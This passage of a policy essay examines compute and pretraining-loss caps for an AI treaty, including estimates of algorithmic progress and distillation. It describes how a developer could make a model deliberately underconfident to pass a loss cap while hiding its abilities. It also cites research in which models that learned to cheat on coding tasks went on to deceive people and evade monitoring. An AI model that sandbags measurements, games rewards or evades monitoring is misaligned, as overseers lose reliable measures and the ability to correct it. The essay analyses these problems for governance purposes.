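where k and γ are again constants. Better methods have the same effect as more compute, so C becomes C × G, the run's effective compute. If the law holds, two models with the same loss had the same effective compute, whatever mixture of chips and cleverness produced it. A limit on loss is therefore a limit on effective compute in pretraining, and an inspector can apply it without knowing G.

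Converting a difference in loss back into orders of magnitude is much harder because the answer depends on L0, which Ho and colleagues couldn't estimate well from their data and left out of most of their models. The next table shows how much the answer changes with L0 when loss falls from 0.76 to 0.69. The exponent γ is 0.15 throughout, a value chosen only for illustration.

| Assumed L0 | Extra effective compute needed | Orders of magnitude |
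|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 times | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 8 times | 0.9 |
| 0.6 | 46 times | 1.7 |

If the cap were set at a loss of 0.76 and danger began at 0.69, the margin might be 0.3 orders of magnitude or 1.7. The parties could still enforce the cap, but they wouldn't know how large the margin was.

### Pachocki's proposal

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports OpenAI's measurements of its own models back to GPT-3.5 and proposes loss as a metric for comparing developers. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between about 0.68 and 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would score 0.69.

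He calls for common limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI systems had reached a concrete milestone, and would then set the next limit. The limits would be an industry standard, not a treaty. He didn't give a number for the first limit, but if it were 0.76 and danger began at the top of the window, the margin would be 0.06 in loss.

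The proposal was well timed in one respect. Cotra and Denain, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as before. A cap on physical FLOP ignores whatever part of this came from better methods, whereas a cap on loss would stop a developer at the same loss however it was reached.

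### The same loss, different capabilities

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company and published its loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it to set a limit. Loss doesn't capture what reinforcement learning adds, developers can manipulate it, and a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

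For the first drawback, he compares loss with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score. As *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, the index uses item response theory, a statistical method that places test difficulty and model ability on a common scale. A model that has taken only some of the tests can still get a score. The figures below are as reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

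| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores on the index are 22 points apart. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its own version of the index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The two versions differ by no more than two points for o1 and o3, so the 22-point gap is equivalent to about a year and a half of progress at the frontier.

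A loss cap can even forbid a weaker model while allowing a stronger one. A limit of 0.89 would have forbidden GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. The problem extends beyond these two models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although almost three years separate them. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning.

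The danger point therefore also moves when measured in loss. Better post-training lets a developer build the same dangerous system from a weaker pretrained model, so the loss at which danger begins rises towards the cap. Effective compute also leaves out post-training improvements if the panel measures G on pretraining alone, as Ho and colleagues do.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how fast open-weight reasoning models improve when loss stays the same. Among models with the same loss, scores on the Epoch index rise 52% as fast as the best score among all the models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the result also holds for the leading companies, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that it would hold, especially once a cap had left post-training and longer reasoning as the only ways to improve models.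 Companies would then put more effort into both, so 52% could be too low.

The capability index would capture these gains, which is an advantage over loss. But it has the usual weaknesses of capability tests, and the size of a point depends on the statistical model, so 10 points at one end of the scale may not mean the same as 10 points at the other.

Loss and the Epoch index may not agree about recent progress. OpenAI's loss has broken sharply from its earlier trend, but the index has not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that models may differ in how well they use several output tokens. Loss scores each prediction separately, so it doesn't capture what a model gains by reasoning at length before it answers.

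### Manipulating the number

Companies normally want their models to score well on tests, but a cap on loss would give them a reason to build models that work well and score badly at predicting text. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives an extreme example. A developer could build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z, because it gives every token containing that letter a probability of zero. Since the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, a single such token in the test would make the model's loss infinite, and the model would pass any cap.

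Any auditor would notice that. A subtler trick is to make the model less confident. If it gives the right token a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.9, the loss on that token rises from 0.11 to 0.69. The model still makes the same choice as long as no other token gets more than 0.5. An auditor who suspected this could rescale the probabilities and undo it. Larsen and colleagues propose that auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities the company had hidden.

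They are less sure about changes that have an innocent explanation. A company might train its model to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in missing words, which might worsen its loss at predicting the next token. An auditor would have to decide whether the company was cheating or had found a better way to train.

Even when nobody cheats, lower loss doesn't always mean greater competence. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, a 2026 paper, proves that a model with lower perplexity can be less accurate. Suppose one model gives the right token a probability of 0.6 in each of ten cases, and so always chooses correctly. Its loss is 0.51. Another gives the right token a probability of 0.99 in nine cases but only 0.1 in the tenth, where it prefers a wrong token. Its loss is only 0.24, even though it gets one case wrong.

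These objections have to be weighed against the alternatives. Commenting on Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Zach Stein-Perlman expects it to be easy to raise a model's perplexity while barely harming the abilities that matter. Davidmanheim agrees that a developer could do this deliberately on a given body of text, but thinks most other plausible measures would be easier to manipulate.

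### Whose tokens, and which text

Even honest figures from two companies aren't comparable, because each company splits text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Each token therefore carries less information and is easier to predict, so Anthropic's models have a lower loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 900. A model that splits the passage into 1,000 tokens has a loss of 0.90 per token, while one that splits it into 1,300 tokens has a loss of 0.69, which is within Pachocki's window. A cap on loss per token would stop the second developer but let the first train much further.

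The remedy is to divide the total by something that doesn't depend on the tokens, such as the number of characters. In reply to Davidmanheim's criticism, OpenAI staff said that this adjustment wouldn't be hard and that Pachocki hadn't made a specific proposal. OpenAI's own curve may have the same problem, though. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that it doesn't correct for a change in the company's token system between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

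Choosing the text on which to measure loss is harder. OpenAI used a held-out part of its own code and Anthropic also uses its own code, so only the slopes of the two curves are comparable, as oaoage notes. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily assemble a shared dataset. It would need to be broad, because a model that predicts one kind of text well may not predict another well. For this reason, Paloma, a benchmark that Smith, Richardson and Dodge (2023) helped build, measures how well a model fits 546 separate kinds of English text and code. Ivanov's result was much the same whether he measured loss on code, web pages or miscellaneous training data, which is somewhat reassuring.

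Loss on a shared text doesn't make models comparable if they learned from different data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. They compared the models on simple tests of ability instead of loss on a fixed text, because a model does better on text that resembles its training data. For runs of 10^19 FLOP, better data had raised efficiency by a factor of 12 and better model design by 3.7. If data matter as much in large runs, loss is least reliable for measuring progress from better data, which has contributed most.

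### Pressure towards reinforcement learning

Kaplan's third drawback is that companies prevented by a limit from improving pretraining will put more work into reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to make a model capable. A model can sometimes earn a high score without doing what its developer wanted. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026), a commentary on Kaplan's reply, cites Anthropic research from November 2025 in which models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring. Kaplan and Pachocki both have an interest in the outcome, since each would be choosing the measure by which others judge his company. The pairs of scores still support Kaplan, and most of them are for OpenAI's models.

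Pachocki himself listed advances outside pretraining as a weakness of his proposal. Larsen and colleagues go further and find it plausible that post-training alone could turn existing pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build even smarter systems despite the cap. If they are right, the margin in loss is already zero or negative for that danger, and no limit at or below the present level would restore it.

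They still support the proposal because a limit on loss would slow AI development, a gap in its coverage is a reason to add further limits, and the industry could amend the standard as people found ways around it. Their support depends on having a reasonable third party judge compliance. They would prefer a version that also restricted research on pretraining methods, because otherwise companies would accumulate improvements that they couldn't yet use and that might leak or come into use all at once. These are good arguments for adopting a limit on loss as one of several ways to slow development, but they don't show that it would keep a known distance from danger, as a margin is meant to.

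### What a treaty could say in each unit

| Unit | Rule a treaty could contain | When inspectors could check it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical FLOP | No run above 10^25 FLOP | Before the run | Better methods |
| Effective compute | No run above 10^25 FLOP divided by the panel's latest G | Before the run, once the panel has published G | Errors in G, and post-training if G excludes it |
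| Pretraining loss | No pretrained model below a set loss per character on a fixed text | During or after the run | Post-training and manipulation |
| Capability index | No model above a set score | After the developer has built the model | Abilities that no benchmark tests |

Only the two rules in FLOP let an inspector stop a run before it starts. A developer can use scaling laws to forecast the loss, but the inspector would have to trust the forecast or wait until the loss could be measured. So the legal limit is best written in physical FLOP, with a clause that lowers it as G rises.

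Loss can then help the panel measure G. The panel could train models of several sizes with the methods of the reference date and plot their loss against compute. If a company reached a given loss with 10^24 FLOP and the curve showed that the older methods would have needed 10^25, the company's methods would be ten times as efficient, and G would be 10. Because a low G keeps the cap high, the company would have an incentive to make its loss look worse. Inspectors would therefore have to run the test themselves and inspect the training data. They would also need to test the finished models for ability, because a panel that used loss alone would have recorded no progress between GPT-4o and o3 and left the cap unchanged.

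## Measured rates of algorithmic progress

In recent years, algorithmic progress has probably used up an order of magnitude of margin about every year. In February 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI gave a best guess that efficiency improves 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. Across that interval, a tenfold gain takes between seven months and 3.3 years. Ho called the evidence shoddy and indicated that his estimate could easily change. The older and more familiar estimate is 3 times a year, or about two years for a tenfold gain, based on data that end in 2023.

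No model has reached the danger point yet, so researchers can't directly measure how fast the compute needed to reach it is falling. They instead measure how fast the compute requirement is falling for tasks that models can already do, such as predicting text or answering exam questions. For each model, they need a release date, an estimate of training compute and an ability score. The datasets are small because companies often keep the compute secret and most tests soon become too easy to tell new models apart. Researchers have mainly used two methods to estimate a rate from them.

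### A line through the cheapest models

The more intuitive method has four steps:

1. Choose a test and a score on it.
2. Find the first model that reached the score, and note its training compute.
3. Go through the later models in order of release, keeping each one that reached the score with less compute than any model before it.
4. Plot the compute of these record-holders on a logarithmic scale against their release dates, and draw the best-fitting straight line.

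The slope of the line is log10(g), so one divided by the slope is the number of years per tenfold.

Two of Alibaba's Qwen models give a simple example. Qwen2.5-72B has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 18 trillion tokens. The usual rule for training compute, with 10% added for post-training, gives 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP. About seven and a half months (0.63 years) later, Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B, which scored higher on tests but took 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train, 1.04 orders of magnitude less. At that pace, g is about 47 and the compute needed falls tenfold in seven months.

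Aaron Scher, the lead author of the draft treaty, used this pair to check the MIRI analysis that put catch-up progress at up to 60-fold a year. For that analysis, from December 2025, he used models released between March 2023 and September 2025. He measured their ability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and drew a line for each of twelve scores. The median slope was 1.21 orders of magnitude a year, which is 16-fold a year, or tenfold every ten months. An average weighted toward the scores he trusted most gave a slope of 1.76, which is 57-fold a year, or tenfold every seven months. After also considering previous research, he settled on the figure of 20-fold a year already mentioned.

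Ho, Denain and colleagues drew similar lines through a different dataset in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Their ten lines gave rates from 2 to 400, with a median of about 10. They considered the method so unreliable that they put it in an appendix, as a check on their main result.

### An equation fitted to many models

The alternative is to fit a single equation, relating capability to compute and date, to all the data at once. In 2024 Ho and colleagues did this with the scaling law for loss, using 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At 8.4 months per halving, the compute needed falls by a factor of 2.7 per year, usually rounded up to 3, and by a factor of ten every 2.3 years.

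The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review for governments, still gives a range from a 2024 study, a factor of 2 to 6 per year, which matches the interval found by Ho and colleagues. But that interval now looks too narrow. According to Epoch AI, a recalculation with updated data widens it to a factor of between 1.5 and 64 per year. At the low end, a tenfold gain takes almost six years, and at the high end, less than seven months.

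For the Rosetta Stone paper, Ho and colleagues used capability instead of loss. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one score, the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and assumed that

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

where b is the quality of a developer's methods and k is the gain from more compute when the methods stay the same. To find k, they looked at Meta's Llama models, because Meta trained each generation in several sizes with the same recipe. On average, ten times the compute added 0.39 to the score. They then calculated b for the models that had set new records for capability, leaving out those known to have learned from larger models. It rose by 0.30 a year. Better methods therefore took 0.39 / 0.30 = 1.3 years to do the work of a tenfold increase in compute, which makes g about 6.

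Much of the uncertainty comes from k. The Llama 2 models alone imply a rate of 4 and the Llama 3.1 models a rate of 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. At a rate of 1, the margin would last forever. Choosing the models for b from the developers with the most efficient methods, instead of those with the most capable models, raises the central estimate from 6 to 9.

Other ways of estimating k don't settle the rate of progress. Estimating k from all models together gives a rate of 2.7 to 3.5 times per year. That is probably too low, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the calculation attributes some of the methods' gains to compute. Fitting compute and date in a single step gives 20 times per year, with a 95% interval of 7 to 40, but the two effects are still hard to separate because compute and date rise together. Depending on the method, the same team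 could therefore have reported from the same data that a tenfold improvement takes anywhere from nine months to 2.3 years.

### Evidence from prices and experiments

A third line of evidence is the price of running a trained model. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) collected the prices of running models on benchmarks between April 2024 and late 2025. For the best-value models, the price of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. Part of this fall came from competition and cheaper chips. To remove the effect of competition, they looked only at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so no seller can charge much more than the cost of the hardware. To remove the effect of cheaper chips, they divided by the fall in chip prices. The remaining fall was about threefold a year.

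This result measures the price of running a model, so its apparent agreement with the older figure for training doesn't confirm that figure. A developer can cut running costs by training a smaller model for longer, which uses more training compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites an estimate that cutting running costs by one order of magnitude takes one to two orders of magnitude of extra training compute. Running prices can therefore fall while the danger point stays where it was. The result also depends on which models are included. On a test of graduate-level science questions, the adjusted price fell 3.2-fold a year for the best-value open models, but it rose slightly when Gundlach and colleagues included all the open models.

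Tadepalli needed a single rate to calculate whether AI research done by AI could accelerate without more chips. He gave half the weight to the fall in the price of running AI systems and a sixth to each of three estimates from training. The result was 2.5 times a year, or a tenfold gain every 2.5 years. His weights suit the question of how much research a fixed stock of chips can do by running AI systems, but a cap on training should be based on the training estimates.

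Controlled experiments avoid the problem of secret data, because the researchers train every model themselves. The MIT FutureTech researchers cited earlier on scale-dependent gains retrained old designs with and without particular innovations. Epoch AI reports that their results imply a 2.2-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency each year for runs of about 10^23 FLOP, or a tenfold gain every 2.9 years. The experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, so this figure depends on extrapolating over five orders of magnitude. It also leaves out post-training. Tadepalli calculates that the innovations that help small and large runs equally improve efficiency by about 9% a year, which would take 26 years to produce a tenfold gain.

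### The estimates side by side

The next table also includes a 2025 estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, who fitted a statistical model. Tadepalli quotes their rate. The intervals aren't all the same kind, so their widths are only roughly comparable.

| Estimate | What it measures | Rate (g) | Interval | Years per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss, 2012–2023, pretraining only | 2.7 | 1.8–6.3 (95%) | 2.3 (1.2–4.0) |
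| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 3.6 | 2.0–37 (95%) | 1.8 (0.6–3.4) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, equation | Capability score, from 2023 | 6 | 1–50 (across Llama generations) | 1.3 (0.6 to no limit) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, lines | Same score | 10 | 2–400 (all lines) | 1.0 (0.4–3.3) |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 | Price of running open models | 3.2 | 1.5–6.8 (90%) | 2.0 (1.2–5.4) |
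| Scher, 2025, median line | Average of ten benchmarks, 2023–2025 | 16 | – | 0.8 |
| Scher, 2025, weighted average | Same | 57 | – | 0.6 |
| Scher, 2025, overall view | Catch-up, all evidence | 20 | 2–200 (80%) | 0.8 (0.4–3.3) |
| Ho, 2026, overall view | All training, including post-training | 10 | 2–50 (80%) | 1.0 (0.6–3.3) |

Most of the newer estimates show faster progress, but this doesn't prove that progress has accelerated, because they include some of the gains from post-training and measure test performance instead of loss. Ho is unsure how fast progress was before post-training became so important.

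Comparisons over longer periods also tend to give slower rates. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3, from 2020, and does much better on a broad test of knowledge. From this, Epoch AI calculates a rate of only 2 to 5 times a year. Ho also compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. At tenfold a year, DeepSeek's methods would be about a million times as efficient, which seems too much for fairly similar designs. Better training data may explain a good part of such a gain, but he isn't sure that the full figure is plausible.

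### Unstable slopes

Some of Scher's lines gave absurd results. At a score of 45, the compute required fell nearly 30,000-fold a year, but at a score of 50 it fell only 2.1-fold. None of the lines ran through more than eight record-holders, and three ran through only two. When Scher added models with less certain compute estimates, one line implied a rate above 10^16-fold a year.

OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. Ho and colleagues point out that a careless reader of the data would conclude that the compute needed for a given level of performance was falling fivefold a month, or about 240-million-fold (5^12) a year.

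Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, argued that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, drove Scher's results. Their developers are widely thought to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any later model would look like a breakthrough in comparison. When Scher reran the analysis without the two models, the weighted average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16.

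Shah accepted that he had been wrong about the two models. He still thought the method unreliable, because the results varied widely and depended heavily on choices that shouldn't matter. Scher replied that he had no confidence in any particular number either. He claimed only that the compute needed to catch up had been falling much faster than threefold a year, and Shah agreed with that.

Their forecasts were closer than the argument suggests. In September 2025, DeepSeek released a model trained with 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP that scored about 66 on the index. Each predicted the least training compute a model would need a year later to score 65.

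| | Compute needed by September 2026 (FLOP) | 80% interval | Implied rate (g) | Months per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10^23 | 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24 | 20 | 9 |
| Shah | 3 × 10^23 | 6 × 10^22 to 10^24 | 13 | 11 |

Shah added that the index would probably overstate true progress, so his own estimate of catch-up progress was lower than 13. Still, a treaty body that had listened to either of them would have planned for a tenfold fall in about a year.

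Shah's point about inefficient developers matters for a cap even though removing the two models changed little. About a week after xAI released Grok 3, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored in the same band and, by outside estimates, had used far less compute. Anthropic can't have made all that progress in a week, so it was already more efficient when xAI finished its run. If Grok 3 had been the first dangerous model, a panel that took its compute as the danger point would have set D too high from the first day, possibly by an order of magnitude. A slower g wouldn't correct that error. The panel should base D on the most efficient developer it knows of.

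Scher acknowledges another bias in drawing the line through the models that used the least compute. An underestimate of a model's compute is likely to produce a new record and pull the line down, whereas an overestimate usually has no effect. An early version of his analysis gave rates of about 200 because the compute figures for a couple of models were wrong.

### Models tuned to the tests

Shah gave two reasons to think that Scher's figures were too high. Developers know which benchmarks their customers look at, and if they train their models specifically for those benchmarks, the compute needed for a given score falls faster than the compute needed for real ability. Test questions can also leak into the training data.

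Ho and colleagues tested for this in 2025. They calculated each model's capability twice, once from benchmarks on which the big companies had published their own results and once from the rest. Models scored 0.12 higher on the first set, which is about two and a half months of progress at the frontier. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps nearly as large, so the difference may be chance. Even if it's real, its effect on g is modest. By the Llama estimate of k, 0.12 is equivalent to doubling compute. If the gap had built up over two years, removing it would lower a rate of 6 to about 4, and a tenfold fall in required compute would take 1.6 years instead of 1.3.

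Shah's third reason was that many recent models reason at length before they answer, which replaces some training compute with compute at the time of use. In the Qwen pair, for example, the newer model needed a tenth of the training compute, but it wrote about seven times as many tokens to complete the index, and by Scher's estimate the whole set of tests cost $38 instead of $3.40. Scher thinks this hardly matters for catastrophic risks, because the cost of one harmful task is usually small. He mentions a study in which AI models broke into software for about $24 per success. Shah replied that today's models are a long way from catastrophe, and that the cost of running them does matter on the most demanding tasks they can do now.

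Scher's argument is the stronger one when applied to a cap on training. A developer who obeys the cap but gets a dangerous capability by running the model for longer still has that capability. The cost of running the model limits how many people can use the capability and how often, but it doesn't move the danger point back up.

### Differences between laboratories

The most damaging objection to the statistical estimates comes from Parker Whitfill, and Ho himself reports it. One of Ho's papers assumed that the quality of methods depends only on the date, as if every company had equally good algorithms and data at any given time. Whitfill argued that this assumption could make the estimated rate much too high or too low, and that true growth might be up to nine times slower.

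Suppose, for example, that one laboratory is always nine times as efficient as another, and neither improves. The less efficient one publishes a model this year, and the more efficient one publishes an equally capable model next year with a ninth of the compute. Anyone who ignores the difference between the laboratories will conclude that g is 9, when it is 1. If the efficient laboratory publishes first, g can be underestimated instead. Both methods are open to this error, since the line through the models that used the least compute also connects models from different laboratories.

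If growth were nine times slower than threefold a year on a logarithmic scale, g would be 1.13 and a tenfold fall would take 19 years. That is hard to reconcile with the gains across the Qwen models or between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, since each set of models came from a single company. Ho calls the objection potentially devastating for his estimate, but still thinks progress of several times a year is likely because different approaches all point to it. A treaty body shouldn't plan for 19 years, but it can reasonably take the objection as a reason to keep rates as low as 2 in its range.

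Secrecy can also make rates of progress differ between developers. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that leading companies may keep their innovations from spreading, which could substantially slow progress for everybody else. That would give the world more time before many developers can build a dangerous system, but the first to build one would be the company with the best secret methods, and outsiders can't measure how fast its algorithms improve.

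### Which rate a cap needs

A cap is meant to prevent anyone from building a dangerous system. Until someone builds one, the relevant rate is the rate of frontier progress, which is progress towards a capability that no model has reached, and after that it is the rate of catch-up progress.

Catch-up progress is usually thought to be faster than frontier progress. Followers know that the goal is possible, may learn how the pioneer reached it, and can use the pioneer's model to produce training data. Scher's lines measure catch-up progress by design, and his rates of 16 to 57 times a year imply a tenfold efficiency gain every seven to ten months. The main estimate by Ho and colleagues comes closest to measuring frontier progress, because it follows the most capable models of each period and leaves out known copies. Its rate of 6 times a year, or 9 for the most efficient methods, implies a tenfold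 gain every 12 to 16 months.

The ranking isn't certain. If adding compute yields diminishing returns at the frontier, older methods might have needed an astronomical amount of it to reach a new capability, as Hernandez and Brown suggested. The true rate of frontier progress could then be very high.

If algorithmic progress is 6x per year at the frontier and 20x per year for catch-up, a margin of two orders of magnitude lasts 2.6 years, provided nobody reaches the danger point in that time. If somebody, perhaps a government working in secret, builds the dangerous system one year after the cap takes effect, and others can then learn from it, the margin runs out sooner. The first year uses up 0.78 of an order of magnitude, and the remaining 1.22 last only 11 months at the catch-up rate, so the cap fails after 1.9 years.

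The change would be hard to undo. Barnett argues that once a dangerous model exists and others know of it, its owner may be unable to prove that every copy is gone. The strongest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. A secret model gives outsiders little help as long as they can't use or steal it, but a treaty body can't count on that.

### Copying from larger models that stay in use

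Using the slower of the frontier and catch-up rates until somebody reaches the danger point works poorly when a cap is lower than the compute of existing models that people may keep using. Developers below the cap can then copy from those strong models. Barnett would allow people to keep using them, which is an attractive part of the plan because nobody has to give up the AI they have.

The main technique is distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model (the student) to give the same answers as a large model (the teacher) to a great many questions. The student learns from worked examples of good performance, so it needs much less compute than the teacher did. In an early case described by Epoch AI, the student kept 97% of the ability of BERT, a language model, with 3% of the compute. That saves 1.5 orders of magnitude of compute in one step, about as much as two years of progress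 at sixfold per year. Researchers normally count only the student's compute, so copying shows up in the data as algorithmic progress.

It isn't clear how much of measured catch-up progress comes from copying. When Ho and colleagues put the known copies back into their data, the rate changed little, from 6 to 5. But their method follows the most capable models, which are the least likely to be copies, and companies seldom disclose what they trained a model on. Ho also notes that some studies tried to exclude copies and still found very fast progress. Copying is therefore probably one of several causes.

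Distillation lets other models reach their teacher's level with less compute, but doesn't by itself take them beyond it, as Epoch AI explains. This helps the cap, because if no existing model is dangerous, a perfect copy isn't either. A cap would also stop the supply of new teachers from growing, so catch-up progress should slow once students have learned what they can from the old models. Scher's rates come from years when companies kept releasing stronger teachers.

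The next question is whether matching an existing model with less compute also reduces the compute needed to get from there to the danger point. Suppose the best existing model took 10^27 FLOP, the cap is 10^25, and the danger point is 10^28, so the margin is three orders of magnitude. At a catch-up rate of 20, developers can match the existing model within the cap after about 18 months. The table shows where they would stand at that point under two opposite assumptions, with frontier progress at a rate of 6.

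| | Copying helps only up to the teacher's level | Copying helps just as much beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Danger point after 18 months (FLOP) | 6 × 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Remaining margin | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Total life of the cap | 3.9 years | 2.8 years |

In the first column, copying doesn't change the margin, and the slower rate is the right one to use. In the second column, the developer still has to go ten times beyond the existing model, but starts from the low-compute copy. The margin then shrinks by about a year, at six months for each order of magnitude between the cap and the best existing model. With a cap of 10^24 FLOP, it would shrink by a year and a half.

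The truth is probably somewhere between the two. After distillation, a student model can keep improving through reinforcement learning, which doesn't depend on the teacher. Ho thinks there is some chance that OpenAI's o3, which was stronger than GPT-4.5, was partly distilled from it. If so, distillation helped a model surpass its teacher.

Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help to develop a directly harmful one, and he allows existing models to stay in use because he believes that none of them is dangerous in this sense. A large model would count as dangerous under this definition if its answers made it much easier to train a dangerous smaller model. So before the parties let a large model stay in use, they should assess both what it can do and what a smaller model could learn from it.

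A treaty could also discourage copying by adding the teacher's compute to the student's, so that any model copied from one above the cap would itself exceed the cap. Inspectors would then have to find out where the training text came from, which a developer could easily disguise. Companies can restrict access to models they run on their own computers, as Anthropic reportedly did when it cut off OpenAI's employees from Claude, but nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. A cautious panel would therefore apply the catch-up rate to the distance between the cap and the strongest model that developers can copy, and the frontier rate only to the distance beyond that model.

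## How a cap would itself change the rate of progress

Researchers have measured algorithmic progress over years in which developers enlarged their training runs several-fold a year. A cap would end that growth. If algorithmic progress depends on that growth, the danger point would fall more slowly than the historical rates imply, and the margin would last longer.

A cap might slow progress in training methods for two reasons. Some methods save more compute in large runs than in small ones, so they appear more effective each year as runs grow, and a cap would limit that growth. Researchers also need compute to find new methods, and a cap could leave them with too little.

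### Methods that gain from scale

The evidence on the first point comes mainly from the MIT FutureTech experiments mentioned earlier, described in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers compared the transformer with the LSTM, the older design it replaced, which reads a text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. They trained both designs at many sizes, up to about 29 million parameters, on the same web text and plotted loss against compute. Each design followed the simplified scaling law given earlier, L = L0 + k / C^γ. The exponent γ was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. An LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute to match a transformer trained with about 10^15 FLOP, and 29 times as much to match one trained with about 3 × 10^16 FLOP.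 The transformer's advantage is therefore scale-dependent, meaning that it grows with compute, and within this range it grows by a factor of about 2.4 for each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute.

Most of the field's other inventions gave small gains that were about the same for runs of every size. Gundlach and colleagues replaced four components of a modern transformer with their 2017 versions. Tests of one component at a time suggested that the four newer versions would together cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.55. They cut it by a factor of only 1.33, and the scaling exponent hardly changed.

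Among the changes Gundlach and colleagues studied, only the transformer and a correction to a rule for allocating compute had effects that depended strongly on scale. Under the original rule, from 2020, developers who got more compute spent most of it on enlarging the model and too little on extra data. The corrected rule, from 2022, was to increase both in the same proportion. The correction mattered little for small runs, but Gundlach and colleagues calculate that it reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they take as the typical size of a notable model's training run in 2023.

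Adding everything up for a run of that size, they get a 3,360-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1-fold a year. For a run of 10^16 FLOP the same inventions were worth only about 20-fold, or 1.3-fold a year. (The 2.2-fold rate quoted earlier comes from the first version of the paper, which gave slightly smaller gains in the experiments, 6.3 and 26, but over 20,000-fold when extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP.)

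### Five orders of magnitude of extrapolation

The 3,360-fold gain comes from extending two fitted curves far beyond the experimental runs, so a small error in either slope produces a large error in the gain. When Gundlach and colleagues raised and lowered the difference between the exponents by 25%, keeping the curves at their measured values at 10^16 FLOP, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. This range is equivalent to a gain of 1.8 to 2.6 times a year, or tenfold every 2.4 to 4.1 years.

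The test may also have been unfair to the LSTM, because researchers have spent years working out how to scale transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs. Better settings might narrow the gap. As a precedent, Gundlach and colleagues mention an older training procedure that seemed much worse than the standard one for transformers until a 2025 study found settings that nearly closed the gap.

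Epoch AI raises a different objection, that scale dependence doesn't fit the most recent history. Capabilities improved in the year before its analysis without much growth in training compute, and Epoch thinks better data is a more likely explanation.

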